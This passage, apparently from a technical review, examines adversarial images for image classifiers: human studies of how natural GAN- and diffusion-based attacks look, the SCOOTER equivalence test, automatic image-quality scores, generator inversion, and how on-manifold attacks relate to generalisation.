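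The task was harder when the noise was in the latent code. Fruend and Stalker suggest that latent noise alters features people use to recognise an image, while pixel noise degrades the picture without necessarily changing what it shows. The result suggests that people are more sensitive to latent changes, but the task measured recognition and doesn't directly show which kind of noise people notice first.

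In a second experiment, observers watched videos made by moving smoothly through the latent space and had to detect a change in direction. They did better than chance even when the change was very small, so people can evidently perceive fine differences between images that all lie on a learned manifold.

A calculation shows how two changes of equal size can have such different effects. Take a portrait of 100 by 100 grey pixels, with values between 0 and 1. One edit shifts every pixel by 0.01, up or down at random. The other shifts 25 pixels at the corner of the mouth by 0.2, which turns a neutral expression into a slight smile. Both have the same length, measured as the square root of the summed squares:

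√10,000 × 0.01 = √25 × 0.2 = 1.

Someone comparing the portraits with the original would probably notice the smile and miss the speckle. The smile is still natural, though, so someone shown only that portrait would have no reason to doubt it. The speckled portrait may look just as real, because a shift of 0.01 is faint. If the speckle were ten times stronger, it could become both noticeable and unnatural.

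People may also miss a change to an image under one set of viewing conditions but find the image unnatural under another. Fruend and Stalker discuss earlier vision experiments that inserted small uniform patches into images or altered their statistical structure. Observers often failed to detect these changes in small patches at the edge of their vision, but Fruend and Stalker argue that the changes still made the images less natural.

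Zhao and colleagues' comparison with FGSM mixes realism with similarity, because it asked whether the changes to the original were natural.

### Which sense of "natural" did each study measure?

The results for GAN-based images are most favourable on legibility, but they include no comparison with pixel noise. In Song and colleagues' study, the success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% come from majority votes of five workers, who could answer "N/A" if a digit didn't look legitimate or belong to any class. The majority was right on 99.6% of genuine scans, so worker error caused few of the failures.

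The rates differed widely between digits. When the GAN was meant to draw an 8, people recognized about 96% of the images as an 8, whichever of the two classifiers was under attack. For a 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. Song and colleagues also attacked classifiers for photographed digits and for faces sorted by gender, with success rates of 84.2% and 91.1%, again based on human labels.

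Poursaeed and colleagues got better results with StyleGAN. Three workers labelled each image, and the majority label matched the true one for 99.7% of noise edits and 98.7% of style edits. Their better generator may be the reason, but the tasks also differed. Their attack started from a picture of a known class and usually took only a few steps. A bedroom may also remain recognisable after more distortion than a handwritten 1.

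The table groups the human judgements by the question people answered. A "real-image score" in the last column is a result for unaltered images on the same question.

| Sense | Study and question | Result against pixel noise | Real-image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Song and colleagues: which digit is this? | Not compared | 99.6% |
| Legibility | Poursaeed and colleagues: what does this show? | Not compared | Not reported |
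| Realism | Zhao and colleagues: does this look handwritten? | Not compared | Not reported |
| Realism | Song and colleagues: which of these two is synthetic? | GAN images harder to spot | A real scan in each pair |
| Realism | Poursaeed and colleagues: real or generated? | Not compared | Not reported |
| Realism | Duan and colleagues: natural and realistic? | PGD and AdvCam about equal; no GAN tested | Not reported |
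| Realism | Irshad and colleagues: how realistic is this sign? | Not compared | 4.17 out of 5 |
| Similarity | Zhao and colleagues: which is closer to the original? | Not compared | Not applicable |
| Realism or similarity | Zhao and colleagues: which changes are more natural? | GAN preferred 78% of the time | Not applicable |
| None of the four | Lau and colleagues: which would you share? | GAN-based portraits preferred | Not reported |

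Song and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of how realistic GAN-based images and images with pixel noise look. The GAN-based images looked more realistic, but the comparison used digits and allowed large pixel changes.

The evidence on similarity is weaker. Zhao and colleagues asked people which of two images was closer to the original. Both images came from latent-space attacks, one on the random forest and one on LeNet. People chose the forest's image 87% of the time, which fits its smaller latent change, but the test did not include pixel noise. Fruend and Stalker's results suggest that images with latent changes may look less similar to the original than images with pixel noise, because people readily notice changes in content.

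None of these studies tested imperceptibility. The traffic-sign study came closest because its participants also rated real signs, but they judged realism rather than whether the images looked edited. Fazlija and colleagues later designed SCOOTER to measure imperceptibility.

Poursaeed and colleagues also showed people 2,400 real photographs but didn't report how many were judged real, so we can't tell how close their generated images came to photographs. People judged 75% of the unattacked StyleGAN images and 71% of the style edits to be real. If the figure for photographs was also 75%, the unattacked images were as convincing as photographs, but if it was 95%, they fell 20 points short and the style edits fell 24 points short.

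## Do diffusion-based adversarial images pass a stricter test with human judges?

Diffusion models usually produce more convincing images than GANs, and papers on diffusion-based attacks often describe their results as imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues tested this in the SCOOTER study by having 346 people rate images from three diffusion-based attacks and three attacks that change colours, and none of the six attacks passed.

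### What the raters did

Each participant judged images from one attack. They saw 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time and in random order, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". They never saw an adversarial image beside its original, so SCOOTER doesn't measure how similar the two look. It also doesn't measure whether people can recognize what an image shows, because nobody was asked to name it.

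The real photographs came from a pool of 2,966 ImageNet pictures. Fazlija and colleagues chose pictures with a single ImageNet object and no watermark, filter or other visible editing. The target classifier also had to label them correctly with high confidence.

Participants knew they were looking for edits. The instructions told them to count strange colouring, unusually sharp edges and social-media filters as modifications, and warned them that some edits would be subtle. Those who rated more images correctly could rank higher on a leaderboard.

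Before the main task, participants had to read five colour-vision plates without a mistake, since most of these attacks change colours. They then had to spot the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks, of which three were badly corrupted photographs and three were images containing a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Anyone who failed two of these checks was excluded. Of the 128 people invited to rate the first attack, 74 provided usable ratings.

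The screening doesn't seem to explain the results. For one attack, Fazlija and colleagues also included seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right. Adding them changed the average rating of the adversarial images from −1.674 to −1.650.

### How to test whether two averages are equal

An attack is imperceptible in SCOOTER's sense if its images get nearly the same average rating as real photographs. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it tests for a difference and may fail to detect one if there are too few raters.

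SCOOTER uses an equivalence test instead, which puts the burden of proof on the attack. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a margin, the largest gap that still counts as practically equal. SCOOTER uses 0.2 points.
2. Estimate the gap Δ, the average rating of real photographs minus that of adversarial images. The statistical model allows for the fact that each participant saw a different random selection of images.
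3. Run two one-sided tests. One starts from the assumption that Δ is below −0.2, and the other from the assumption that it is above 0.2.
4. Declare the two averages equivalent only if the data reject both assumptions, each with a p-value below 0.05.

Suppose the estimated gap is 0.10. With a standard error of 0.03, the estimate is more than three standard errors below the upper limit, so the attack passes. With a standard error of 0.08, it is only 1.25 standard errors below, so the attack fails. An ordinary test on the second set of ratings would find no significant difference, which a careless researcher might report as proof that the attack is imperceptible.

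The margin and the number of raters both came from a simulation. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) had planned at least 600 raters per attack in an earlier outline of the project, *How Real Is Real?*. After collecting ratings from 61 to 74 people for each colour-based attack, Fazlija and colleagues drew random groups of 50 raters, 50 million times per attack. The average rating of real photographs never differed from its overall value by more than about 0.2, so they set the margin at 0.2 and judged 50 raters sufficient. The margin therefore reflects chance variation between groups of raters, not how large a difference would matter to an attacker.

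The simulation understates that variation because two groups of 50 drawn from 61 people share most of their members. Correcting for the overlap roughly doubles the typical variation, to about 0.06 points, which is still very small compared with the gaps in the results.

### Six attacks, six failures

SemAdv, the simplest of the colour-based attacks, shifts a picture's hue and saturation. NCF recolours each segment with colours realistic for that kind of object, and cAdv recolours regions with a network trained to colourise greyscale photographs. DiffAttack and ACA alter latents in Stable Diffusion. AdvPP samples images that are likely to fool the classifier and that also score as close in meaning to the original under a diffusion model.

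| Attack | Type | Raters | Attempts that fooled the classifier | Mean, real photographs | Mean, adversarial images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 74 | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.984 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.593 |
| NCF | Colour | 61 | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.716 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.106 |
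| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.870 |

Even the smallest gap, AdvPP's, is more than five times the margin. For all six attacks, the p-value of the test against the upper limit was 1.000. A p-value this close to 1 means that the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would be highly significant, whereas failing an equivalence test normally just leaves equality unproven.

The diffusion-based attacks did better on average, but SemAdv had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the real photographs. Participants in those two groups gave the real photographs lower ratings and spent about eight seconds on each image, compared with six to seven in the other groups.

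Fazlija and colleagues describe the flaws that made the images recognizable as altered. DiffAttack produced unrealistically smooth textures and damaged written text, while AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed things in the background. ACA in effect drew new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, with an abstract-looking main object and little background detail.

The ACA result is the most relevant to the claim about naturalness, because ACA is meant to search a manifold of natural images. People could usually tell that its images weren't ordinary photographs. The visible flaws may come from the attack or from Stable Diffusion, whose reconstructions of photographs may look flawed even without an attack. Poursaeed and colleagues separated these two causes for StyleGAN, but SCOOTER can't because it has no ratings of unattacked reconstructions.

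AdvPP's lead may also partly reflect how the images were selected. AdvPP fooled the classifier on only 241 of the 2,966 photographs, and participants saw only images that fooled it. These may have come from the photographs that needed the least alteration.

The other attacks follow roughly the same pattern. NCF succeeded most often and had the largest gap. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that a high success rate isn't associated with high imperceptibility, but there are hints in their figures of a stronger relationship, a trade-off between the two. A fair ranking would compare attacks at equal success rates.

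### Would a different target or question have changed the verdict?

The attacks targeted a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose it as a realistic and demanding target. They acknowledge that the attacks may have needed larger changes to fool it than to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, and they noticed that the colours in NCF's and cAdv's images were more conspicuous than in the papers that introduced those attacks.

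To check whether the choice of target mattered, they ran the finished images through four ordinary classifiers. They found almost no correlation between an image's human rating and the number of classifiers it fooled (between −0.16 and 0.08, depending on the attack), so they infer that the result isn't specific to the target. But the attacks had created all these images to fool the robust model, so the check can't show how the images would have looked if the attacks had aimed at an easier target.

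SCOOTER also can't rank on-manifold against off-manifold examples, because neither the main study nor its appendices include a pixel-space attack with a small norm budget. The appendices describe a seventh study, which tested GA-DMI-FSA. This attack limits its changes in a learned latent space and works without access to the target. Real photographs averaged 0.487 and adversarial images −0.518. The gap of 1.006 is slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but the attack fooled the target on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs. It also failed the equivalence test.

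Imperceptibility is a harder standard to meet than realism. In SCOOTER, a photo with a social-media filter counts as modified, even though nobody would doubt that a camera took it. The margin is also strict. If people rate an attack's images exactly like real photographs, except that one image in ten drops from "probably real" to "definitely modified", the average falls by 0.3 and the attack fails.

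This strictness doesn't explain the six failures, however. The attacks would have failed even with a much wider margin, because all six averages for adversarial images were below zero, meaning that people leaned towards "modified" in every case.

The raters had a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented, so the sample does not represent the general public. The appendices break the ratings down by age and sex, and the result does not reverse in any group.

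### Why cAdv did so much better in its original study

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced cAdv and a second attack, tAdv, which adds texture from another picture. In the paper's user study, 598 crowd workers saw pairs of images, one adversarial and one unaltered, and chose the realistic one. People who can't tell the difference should choose the adversarial image half the time. The workers chose the best version of cAdv 47.6% of the time and the best version of tAdv 43.3%.

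The version of cAdv closest to SCOOTER's settings scored 47.3%, but in SCOOTER its images averaged −1.674, near the bottom of the scale. The two studies differed in almost every way.

| | Bhattad and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the realistic image from a pair | Rate how modified a single image looks |
| Viewing time | Three seconds per pair | No fixed limit; about six seconds per image |
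| Target classifier | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks |
| Goal of the attack | One particular wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Photographs | 200, from ten classes | A pool of 2,966, from almost all 1,000 classes |
| Result for cAdv | Chosen as realistic 47.3% to 47.6% of the time | 2.593 points below real photographs |

People given three seconds to view two pictures have little time to notice an oddly coloured patch, especially if they haven't just read a list of things to look for. The classifier probably mattered as well. cAdv keeps adjusting an image's colours until the classifier gives the wrong answer with a stable confidence, so it can make larger changes against a tougher classifier. It fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time, even when it had to produce a particular wrong label. It fooled the robust model 30.8% of the time, although any wrong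 label counted as a success.

How the images were paired may also have moved the original scores closer to 50%. Bhattad and colleagues report that workers favoured some subjects over others. For a pixel-space attack whose noise is hard to see, workers chose the adversarial image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser (a kind of duck) and 27% of the time when it showed a photocopier. Both figures should have been close to 50% if every pair had contained the same photograph with and without faint noise. Many pairs therefore seem to have shown two different subjects, and workers may have chosen the subject they preferred without noticing any alteration.

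No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

Unlike SCOOTER, the original study includes a comparison with pixel noise. Workers chose images from two pixel-space attacks with small perturbations about 50% of the time, slightly more often than they chose cAdv's. Bhattad and colleagues then strengthened one of these attacks to bring its perturbations closer in size to cAdv's, whose largest pixel change averaged more than 0.4 of the full range. Workers chose the strengthened attack's images 35.5% of the time when the largest change averaged 0.21, and 33.2% when it averaged 0.35.

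A smooth colour change can therefore be much larger than pixel noise and still look more realistic. But an attacker who can fool an ordinary classifier with faint noise gains nothing in realism by recolouring the picture. cAdv changes the colour hints given to a colourising network, so it isn't a latent-space attack in the usual sense. The pattern still matches Song, Kushman and colleagues' results for digits, where the GAN attack looked better than visible pixel noise.

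### Can automatic scores stand in for people?

A full SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so researchers often rely on automatic scores. Fazlija and colleagues compared several kinds of automatic scores with their human ratings.

Distribution-based scores, such as FID, compare one set of images with another. SCOOTER used FID's formula, the Fréchet distance, with features from a newer neural network, DINOv2. This score ranked the six attacks in exactly the reverse order of their average human ratings. NCF, whose images people found the most obviously modified, had the best score (147), and AdvPP had the worst (1,865).

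Part of this reversal may be an artefact of sample size. Fréchet distances tend to be larger when there are fewer images, and the comparison used about 2,700 images from NCF but only 241 from AdvPP. Two other distribution-based scores matched human judgments better, placing SemAdv and AdvPP at or near the top. But when Fazlija and colleagues combined all their automatic scores into one ranking, NCF came first, with AdvPP and ACA last.

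Full-reference scores compare each altered image with its own original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15, including the widely used LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM, by correlating each with the average human rating of every image. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score ordered the images just as people did, and 0 would mean no relation. The most consistent was TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to judge image quality:

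| Attack | Correlation of TOPIQ with human ratings |
|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.459 |
| DiffAttack | 0.267 |
| ACA | 0.135 |
| NCF | 0.127 |
| AdvPP | 0.097 |
| cAdv | −0.057 |

Some of these correlations are low partly because the human ratings are noisy. Judging by the numbers of ratings and images, about two people rated each image from NCF, DiffAttack and ACA. But AdvPP images had about ten raters each on average, and the correlation for those images was still close to zero.

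Full-reference scores also don't match the raters' task, because they estimate similarity to an original that the raters never saw. A picture of a dog in a completely different pose from the original would score poorly even if it looked like a perfect photograph. A good copy with one garbled word on a sign could score well even if raters could tell from that word that it was fake.

A multimodal model did somewhat better. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the participants' instructions and had it rate every image. It rated about 89–95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack negatively, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.498, while people's average was −0.519. It was therefore least reliable on the most convincing images, the ones an attack's designer most needs to check, though newer models may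 do better.

### What papers on diffusion attacks report

According to Fazlija and colleagues, the papers that introduced DiffAttack, ACA and AdvDiffuser rely only on automatic scores. The 2024 paper on AdvPP and a 2025 paper on AdvDiff, another diffusion-based attack, used human raters. In SCOOTER's review of the field, however, no earlier human study adequately measures how imperceptible unrestricted attacks are. Most omit safeguards such as attention checks or a calculation of how many raters they need.

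Huang and Tang say that ScoreAdv consistently produces the most natural images, and their main text supports this with example pictures and the automatic scores FID, LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM. ScoreAdv has the best value on all four, but its lead over AdvDiffuser is small (e.g. an FID of 44.9 against 45.4). Such scores track human ratings only weakly, so differences of this size are weak evidence of which images people would find more natural.

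The scores can also rank attacks differently from one paper to another. Huang and Tang report a much better FID for DiffAttack (48.6) than for NCF (70.9). SCOOTER reports the opposite order, with Fréchet distances of 696 for DiffAttack and 147 for NCF. The studies used different feature networks, target classifiers and numbers of images, any of which could explain the reversal.

ScoreAdv's advantage over pixel noise depends on how strong the noise is allowed to be, as in the GAN studies. The PGD images in the comparison have a PSNR of 23.9 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 6% of the range from black to white, which is strong noise by the field's standards. But people in Duan and colleagues' survey usually called photographs natural after PGD had changed the main object's pixels by up to about the same amount.

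Song and colleagues' 2026 attack, which searches over written editing instructions, uses a multimodal model, Gemma 4 E4B, to reject implausible edits. The model receives the original and edited pictures side by side, along with the requested change, so its task is easier than GPT-4o's was in SCOOTER. Still, GPT-4o failed to flag most of AdvPP's images, which is a good reason to compare such a model's judgments with people's before relying on them.

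## When does a generator's output look wrong or change its true label?

ACA searches among images that Stable Diffusion can generate, but people in the SCOOTER study usually judged the results to be modified. An attack confined to a generator's images can fail in several ways. Some generators can produce images unlike anything in their training data, and some must produce in-between images that belong to no class. Inversion can degrade a photograph before the attack begins. An edited image can also look natural but belong to a different class, so that the classifier is correct to change its label.

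### Digits from a face generator

A generator trained only on celebrity faces can draw a handwritten digit. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, found latent codes that make a face GAN do this. They call the results out-domain examples. To find a code, they choose a target image ẋ and minimise

d(ẋ, G(z)) + ρ(z),

where d measures the difference between the target and the generated image, and ρ is a penalty that grows as the code looks less like a draw from the prior. This is ordinary inversion, applied to an image from outside the generator's domain.

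They measured the effect on small GANs that generate 32-by-32-pixel images. The 128 targets came from collections of handwritten characters, faces, shoes and other objects. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with codes of 512 numbers reproduced these targets with a typical pixel error of about 6% of the full range, compared with about 10% for codes of 100 numbers.

Holding codes near the prior excludes extreme codes but doesn't prevent this. The penalty ρ already makes the averages of a code's entries, and of their squares, cubes and fourth powers, match those of a normal prior. Between 99% and 100% of the resulting codes passed a statistical test of whether their entries could have come from the prior. Genuine codes should pass about 95% of the time, so a defender who relied on the test would have no reason to suspect the out-domain codes.

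The test fails because it ignores the order of the entries. Shuffling a code leaves all its averages unchanged but changes the image the generator produces, and 100 numbers can be arranged in more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders. Probability density doesn't help either, because under a standard normal prior it depends only on the code's distance from the origin, so an out-domain code can have the same density as a code for an ordinary face. Out-domain codes fill such a tiny part of the latent space that random sampling will practically never find one, though a directed search can.

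Some generators were harder to misuse. A GAN trained on digits with coloured backgrounds couldn't reproduce the targets, and its typical pixel error stayed at about 20% or more. Pasquini and colleagues link this to the lack of variety in its training images. A GAN with a different architecture, ResNet, was also harder to misuse, even when trained on CIFAR-10. They suspect the architecture is responsible but don't test this.

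These results show that an image can be on the learned manifold and still be far from the true one, but not how often an adversarial attack produces such an image. Pasquini and colleagues deliberately searched for foreign pictures, while an attacker only wants a wrong label and usually stays close to the code of a real image. Staying close probably protects better than checking codes against the prior, but not completely. When Pasquini and colleagues moved in a straight line from a face's code to a digit's code, the hair and the highlight on the forehead gradually deformed into the digit. An attack that moved some way in such a direction would produce a damaged face.

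### Bridges between classes

Suppose one GAN generates all ten digits, and an attacker moves its latent code continuously from one that produces a 0 to one that produces a 1. Small changes to the code make small changes to the image, so the 0 must turn into the 1 gradually. If no real scans lie between the two classes, the generator must produce some images that are neither a 0 nor a 1.

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, state this observation as a theorem. They count the connected pieces of the region where probability density exceeds a threshold. A bell-curve prior has one such piece, while data with ten well-separated classes have at least ten. They argue that a continuous generator can't match the data if its prior mixes fewer bell curves than the data have pieces. Some images must then have a density above the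 threshold under the generator but below it in the real data.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that likely codes always produce likely images. Suppose that real images are either all black or all white, and that a generator's code is a single number z drawn from a standard bell curve. If the generator draws black when z is below −0.1, white when z is above 0.1, and shades of grey in between, about 8% of its images will be grey. If it makes the same transition between −0.01 and 0.01, only 0.8% will be. A continuous generator must produce some grey, but it can make grey very rare, so the theorem doesn't establish that such bridges are common. If the real data also contain a little bell-curve noise, a continuous generator can even match two separate clusters exactly.

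Jang and colleagues' experiments show visible bridges between classes, although only in two-dimensional toy data. They trained normalising flows on two interlocking half-moons, three spirals and two concentric circles. Flows whose prior had one fewer bell curve than there were classes joined the classes together. Flows with one bell curve per class, trained class by class, generally kept them apart, but the bridge between the half-moons came back when their two bell curves lay side by side instead of one above the other.

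Jang and colleagues studied a defence that replaces each input with the generator's nearest possible output. They moved points 0.2 units off the half-moons and checked whether the defence returned them to their original positions. With the class-blind flow, the returned points were on average 0.65 units from those positions, farther away than before the defence was applied. With the class-by-class flow, the average was 0.15 units. Some of the failed searches ended on a bridge, and others started in the wrong class. The class-by-class method fixed both problems, so these figures don't isolate the effect of bridges.

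They didn't run an attack through the generator, but there is reason to think one would tend to end on a bridge. Suppose a classifier labels every real 0 and 1 correctly. As the code moves from a 0 to a 1, the predicted label has to change on the bridge between them. An attack that stops at the first wrong label will stop there, with a picture that is neither digit. The more accurate the classifier is on real images, the fewer other places the attack can succeed.

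Using a separate generator for each class removes the in-between images that connect one class to another, but the images within a class can also form separate groups. For example, a generator that produces portraits with and without glasses must also produce some faces with half-formed glasses.

Topology can also cause a generator to miss real data. On the concentric circles, the class-by-class flow kept the two rings apart but left a gap in the outer one. Real data in that gap have low probability under the generator.

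### Damage done by inversion

An attack on a real photograph x starts from its reconstruction, G(z), which may already look different.

In StyleGAN, the attacker can partly choose where this error appears. StyleGAN normally uses the same style code, a list of 512 numbers, in every layer. Many photographs can't be reproduced accurately from a single style code, so inversion methods often use a larger space, called W+, in which each layer gets its own code. These codes need not be ones that StyleGAN would compute itself. For a generator with 18 layers, W+ has 9,216 dimensions. Using W+ makes reconstructions much more accurate, but Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* that codes that reconstruct an image well don't always give good results when edited.

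Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, call this the distortion-editability trade-off. They compared an encoder trained mainly for accurate reconstruction with another, e4e, whose training also penalised differences between the layers' style codes and used a discriminator to make each code resemble those that StyleGAN computes. The reconstructions from e4e were usually less accurate. On faces, LPIPS, which estimates perceived difference, was 0.23 for e4e and 0.17 for the other encoder.

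In a user study, 87 people saw pairs of images, one from each encoder, and chose the more realistic.

| Subject | Chose e4e, unedited reconstructions | Chose e4e, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Cars | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Horses | 93.5% | 86.5% |

On faces, people only slightly preferred e4e's reconstructions before editing, but afterwards they chose its images six times as often as the other encoder's. A code can therefore have a flaw that appears only when the code is changed. FID gave the less popular encoder the better score on edited faces (62.5 against 81.1). The edits were deliberate changes to attributes such as pose and gender, but an attack also changes the code, so it could expose the same flaw.

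To separate inversion error from the attack's effect, a study needs three images: the photograph x, the unattacked reconstruction G(z) and the attacked image G(z + λ). The difference between x and G(z) is the inversion error, and the difference between G(z) and G(z + λ) is the attack's effect. The classifier should also label G(z) correctly, since otherwise the attack may not have caused the mistake on G(z + λ).

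In this comparison, the effects of a hidden flaw in the code could still be mistaken for effects of the attack. Tov and colleagues exposed such a flaw using a car that StyleGAN had generated, so they knew its exact code. They edited that code, then inverted the original picture into W+ and applied the same edits to the recovered code. The two starting pictures looked alike, but the edits to the recovered code warped the car. An attack study could attack generated images from both their known codes and their recovered codes. If only the images made from recovered codes look wrong, inversion is the cause.

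Later papers on inversion claim to ease the trade-off. *Balancing Reconstruction and Editing Quality of GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (2023) reports that a different choice of latent space improves edits without making reconstructions less accurate. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) reports accurate reconstructions that remain easy to edit. It achieves this partly by slightly altering the generator, as *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) notes. But this also changes the learned manifold, so an attack that used this method would be confined to a manifold adjusted to fit the photograph.

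### When a 5 really becomes a 6

An attack can avoid all these faults and still fail because the new picture is a good example of another class. This happened when Stutz and colleagues used one VAE-GAN for all classes. They cut the latent budget η from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the changes small, but some of the resulting characters still changed class. Classifiers trained on these images with the original labels did slightly worse on ordinary test images than normally trained ones, as one would expect if some labels were wrong.

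**Class-specific decoders** are Stutz and colleagues' main safeguard. An image made by a decoder trained only on 5s should be a 5. But their definition of an on-manifold adversarial example requires the original label to remain the most probable one. If 5s and 6s are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(5 | x̃) > p(6 | x̃) exactly when p(x̃ | 5) > p(x̃ | 6).

The decoder for 5s helps only with p(x̃ | 5), the probability that someone writing a 5 would produce this image. A scrawl that could be a 5 may still be much more likely to be a 6. Out-domain examples raise further doubt because they show that a generator can draw things absent from its training data.

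**Auxiliary classifiers** offer weaker protection. Pasquini and colleagues also attacked GANs that take a class label and are trained with an auxiliary classifier. They fixed the label and searched only over the code, and still reproduced every foreign target under all ten labels, though somewhat less accurately than with GANs without labels. Their search didn't use the auxiliary classifier, so this shows only that training with one is not enough. Song, Kushman and colleagues did use one during their search, but people still recognised only about half of the images intended as 1s.

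**Human labels** are the most direct check, but collecting them is too slow to guide each step of a search, so researchers normally use them to discard failures afterwards. The labellers also need a "none of these" option, or they will have to assign a class to images from a bridge. For some tasks, the labellers' agreement is the only standard available. If an attack alters a portrait that a classifier sorts by gender, the new face belongs to no real person whose gender could be checked.

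**A known generating process** makes true labels much easier to determine, but only for synthetic data. In the FONTS dataset, the program keeps the letter fixed while the attack transforms it, so the intended letter is known, but people may still misread it. FONTS allows rotations of up to 90 degrees, and a capital I with serifs on its side looks much like an H, which is also in the dataset. Kindermans and Staats's squiggles avoid this problem because their program recomputes the label from the altered curve.

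For real photographs, only human labelers can determine whether the attack changed an image's true label. Class-specific generators still help by reducing the number of images people have to reject.

### What have better generators changed?

Some of the best-known failures come from weak generators. Stutz and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted CelebA faces, shrunk to 56 by 48 pixels, into male and female. They say most of their on-manifold adversarial faces were not very realistic because their VAE-GANs had difficulty approximating the manifold of faces. The irregular "A" they report in FONTS is poor evidence that the attack itself made the image look wrong, because their VAE-GANs produced some malformed letters even without an attack.

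StyleGAN largely solved this problem for unattacked images. In Poursaeed and colleagues' study, people took about three-quarters of them for real. A better generator should also need less correction during inversion, but the other difficulties remain. Deterministic diffusion models also map noise to images continuously, so they too have to draw something between separate kinds of image. A prompt can narrow the subject, much as a class label does, but the images for one prompt can still fall into separate groups. A more realistic generator can also still change the true label, for example by drawing a more convincing 6 when the attacker needed a 5.

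Confining an attack to a generator's images may be less meaningful when the generator has greater capacity. Pasquini and colleagues found that GANs with longer codes and more varied training data reproduced foreign images more accurately. Longer codes also help with inversion because they can record more of a photograph's detail. Tov and colleagues describe StyleGAN's extended latent space as much larger than the space of all natural images. Stable Diffusion can draw cartoons and paintings as well as photographs, so its ability to produce an image is much weaker evidence that the image looks like a real photograph than the same ability in a generator trained on one kind of photograph.

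## Does robustness to one kind protect against the other?

A classifier that resists pixel noise may still fail when a stroke gets thicker, and vice versa. Stutz and colleagues argue that these are separate problems. In their view, on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes, which better learning should reduce, while off-manifold examples are largely unrelated to how well a classifier has learned its task.

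### The generalisation argument

The argument for on-manifold examples has four steps:

1. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data distribution can produce.
2. Its original label is still the most probable one, so the classifier's answer is wrong.
3. A wrong answer on an image that the distribution can produce is a generalisation error, the kind of mistake that a test set measures.
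4. A classifier with fewer test errors should therefore have fewer on-manifold adversarial examples.

To check the last step, Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked them all. On FONTS and EMNIST, test errors and the success rate of latent-space attacks fell together as the training set grew. The relation was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They attribute this to the VAE-GANs, whose adversarial images were not close enough to the classifier's real mistakes. Step 1 therefore holds only as far as the learned manifold matches the true one.

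By contrast, more training data reduced test errors but hardly changed the success rate of pixel-space attacks, unless the training included adversarial examples. The extra scans include more ways of writing an 8, but none has the speckled background that a pixel-space attack can produce.

### Errors too rare for a test set

Step 4 doesn't strictly follow from step 3. Test error is an average over images as they normally occur, while an attacker looks for the worst image within reach.

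Suppose a classifier errs only when one entry of the latent code lies between 0.500 and 0.501. If that entry follows a standard normal distribution, about one image in 2,800 falls in this range, so a test set of 10,000 images would contain three or four errors. An attacker who can change the entry by up to 0.3 can move it into the range from anywhere between 0.2 and about 0.8, which covers 21% of images. If more training halves the width of the range, the test error also halves, but 21% of images remain vulnerable. A gradient search might miss such a narrow range, even though it is within the attacker's reach.

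*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues on concentric spheres, reports something similar for trained networks. A search restricted to the manifold still found errors when the test error rate was below 1 in 10 million. The paper also concludes that the only way to make a classifier much more robust on this dataset is to reduce its test error, so it agrees with Stutz and colleagues about the direction of the effect.

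The effect can be very small, though. In the earlier example, all the errors lie in one round cap of a sphere in 500 dimensions. Cutting the error rate 100,000-fold, from 1% to 1 in 10 million, increases the average distance to the cap only from about a tenth of a radius to just under a quarter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that this geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere.

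### Training in pixel space and latent space

Adversarial training makes a classifier practise on attacks. At each step, the attacker searches for images that fool the current classifier, and training then adjusts the classifier to give those images their original labels. The two versions differ only in where the attacker searches:

- pixel space: minimise the sum over training images of max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε;
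- latent space: minimise the sum over training images of max L(f(G(z + λ)), y), subject to ‖λ‖∞ ≤ η.

Stutz and colleagues found that latent-space training reduced errors on ordinary test images. The gain was largest on FONTS, particularly with few training images. It was smaller on EMNIST and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator matched the data less well. When they replaced the generator with adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and other simple transformations, the gain returned on both datasets. Random transformations helped less.

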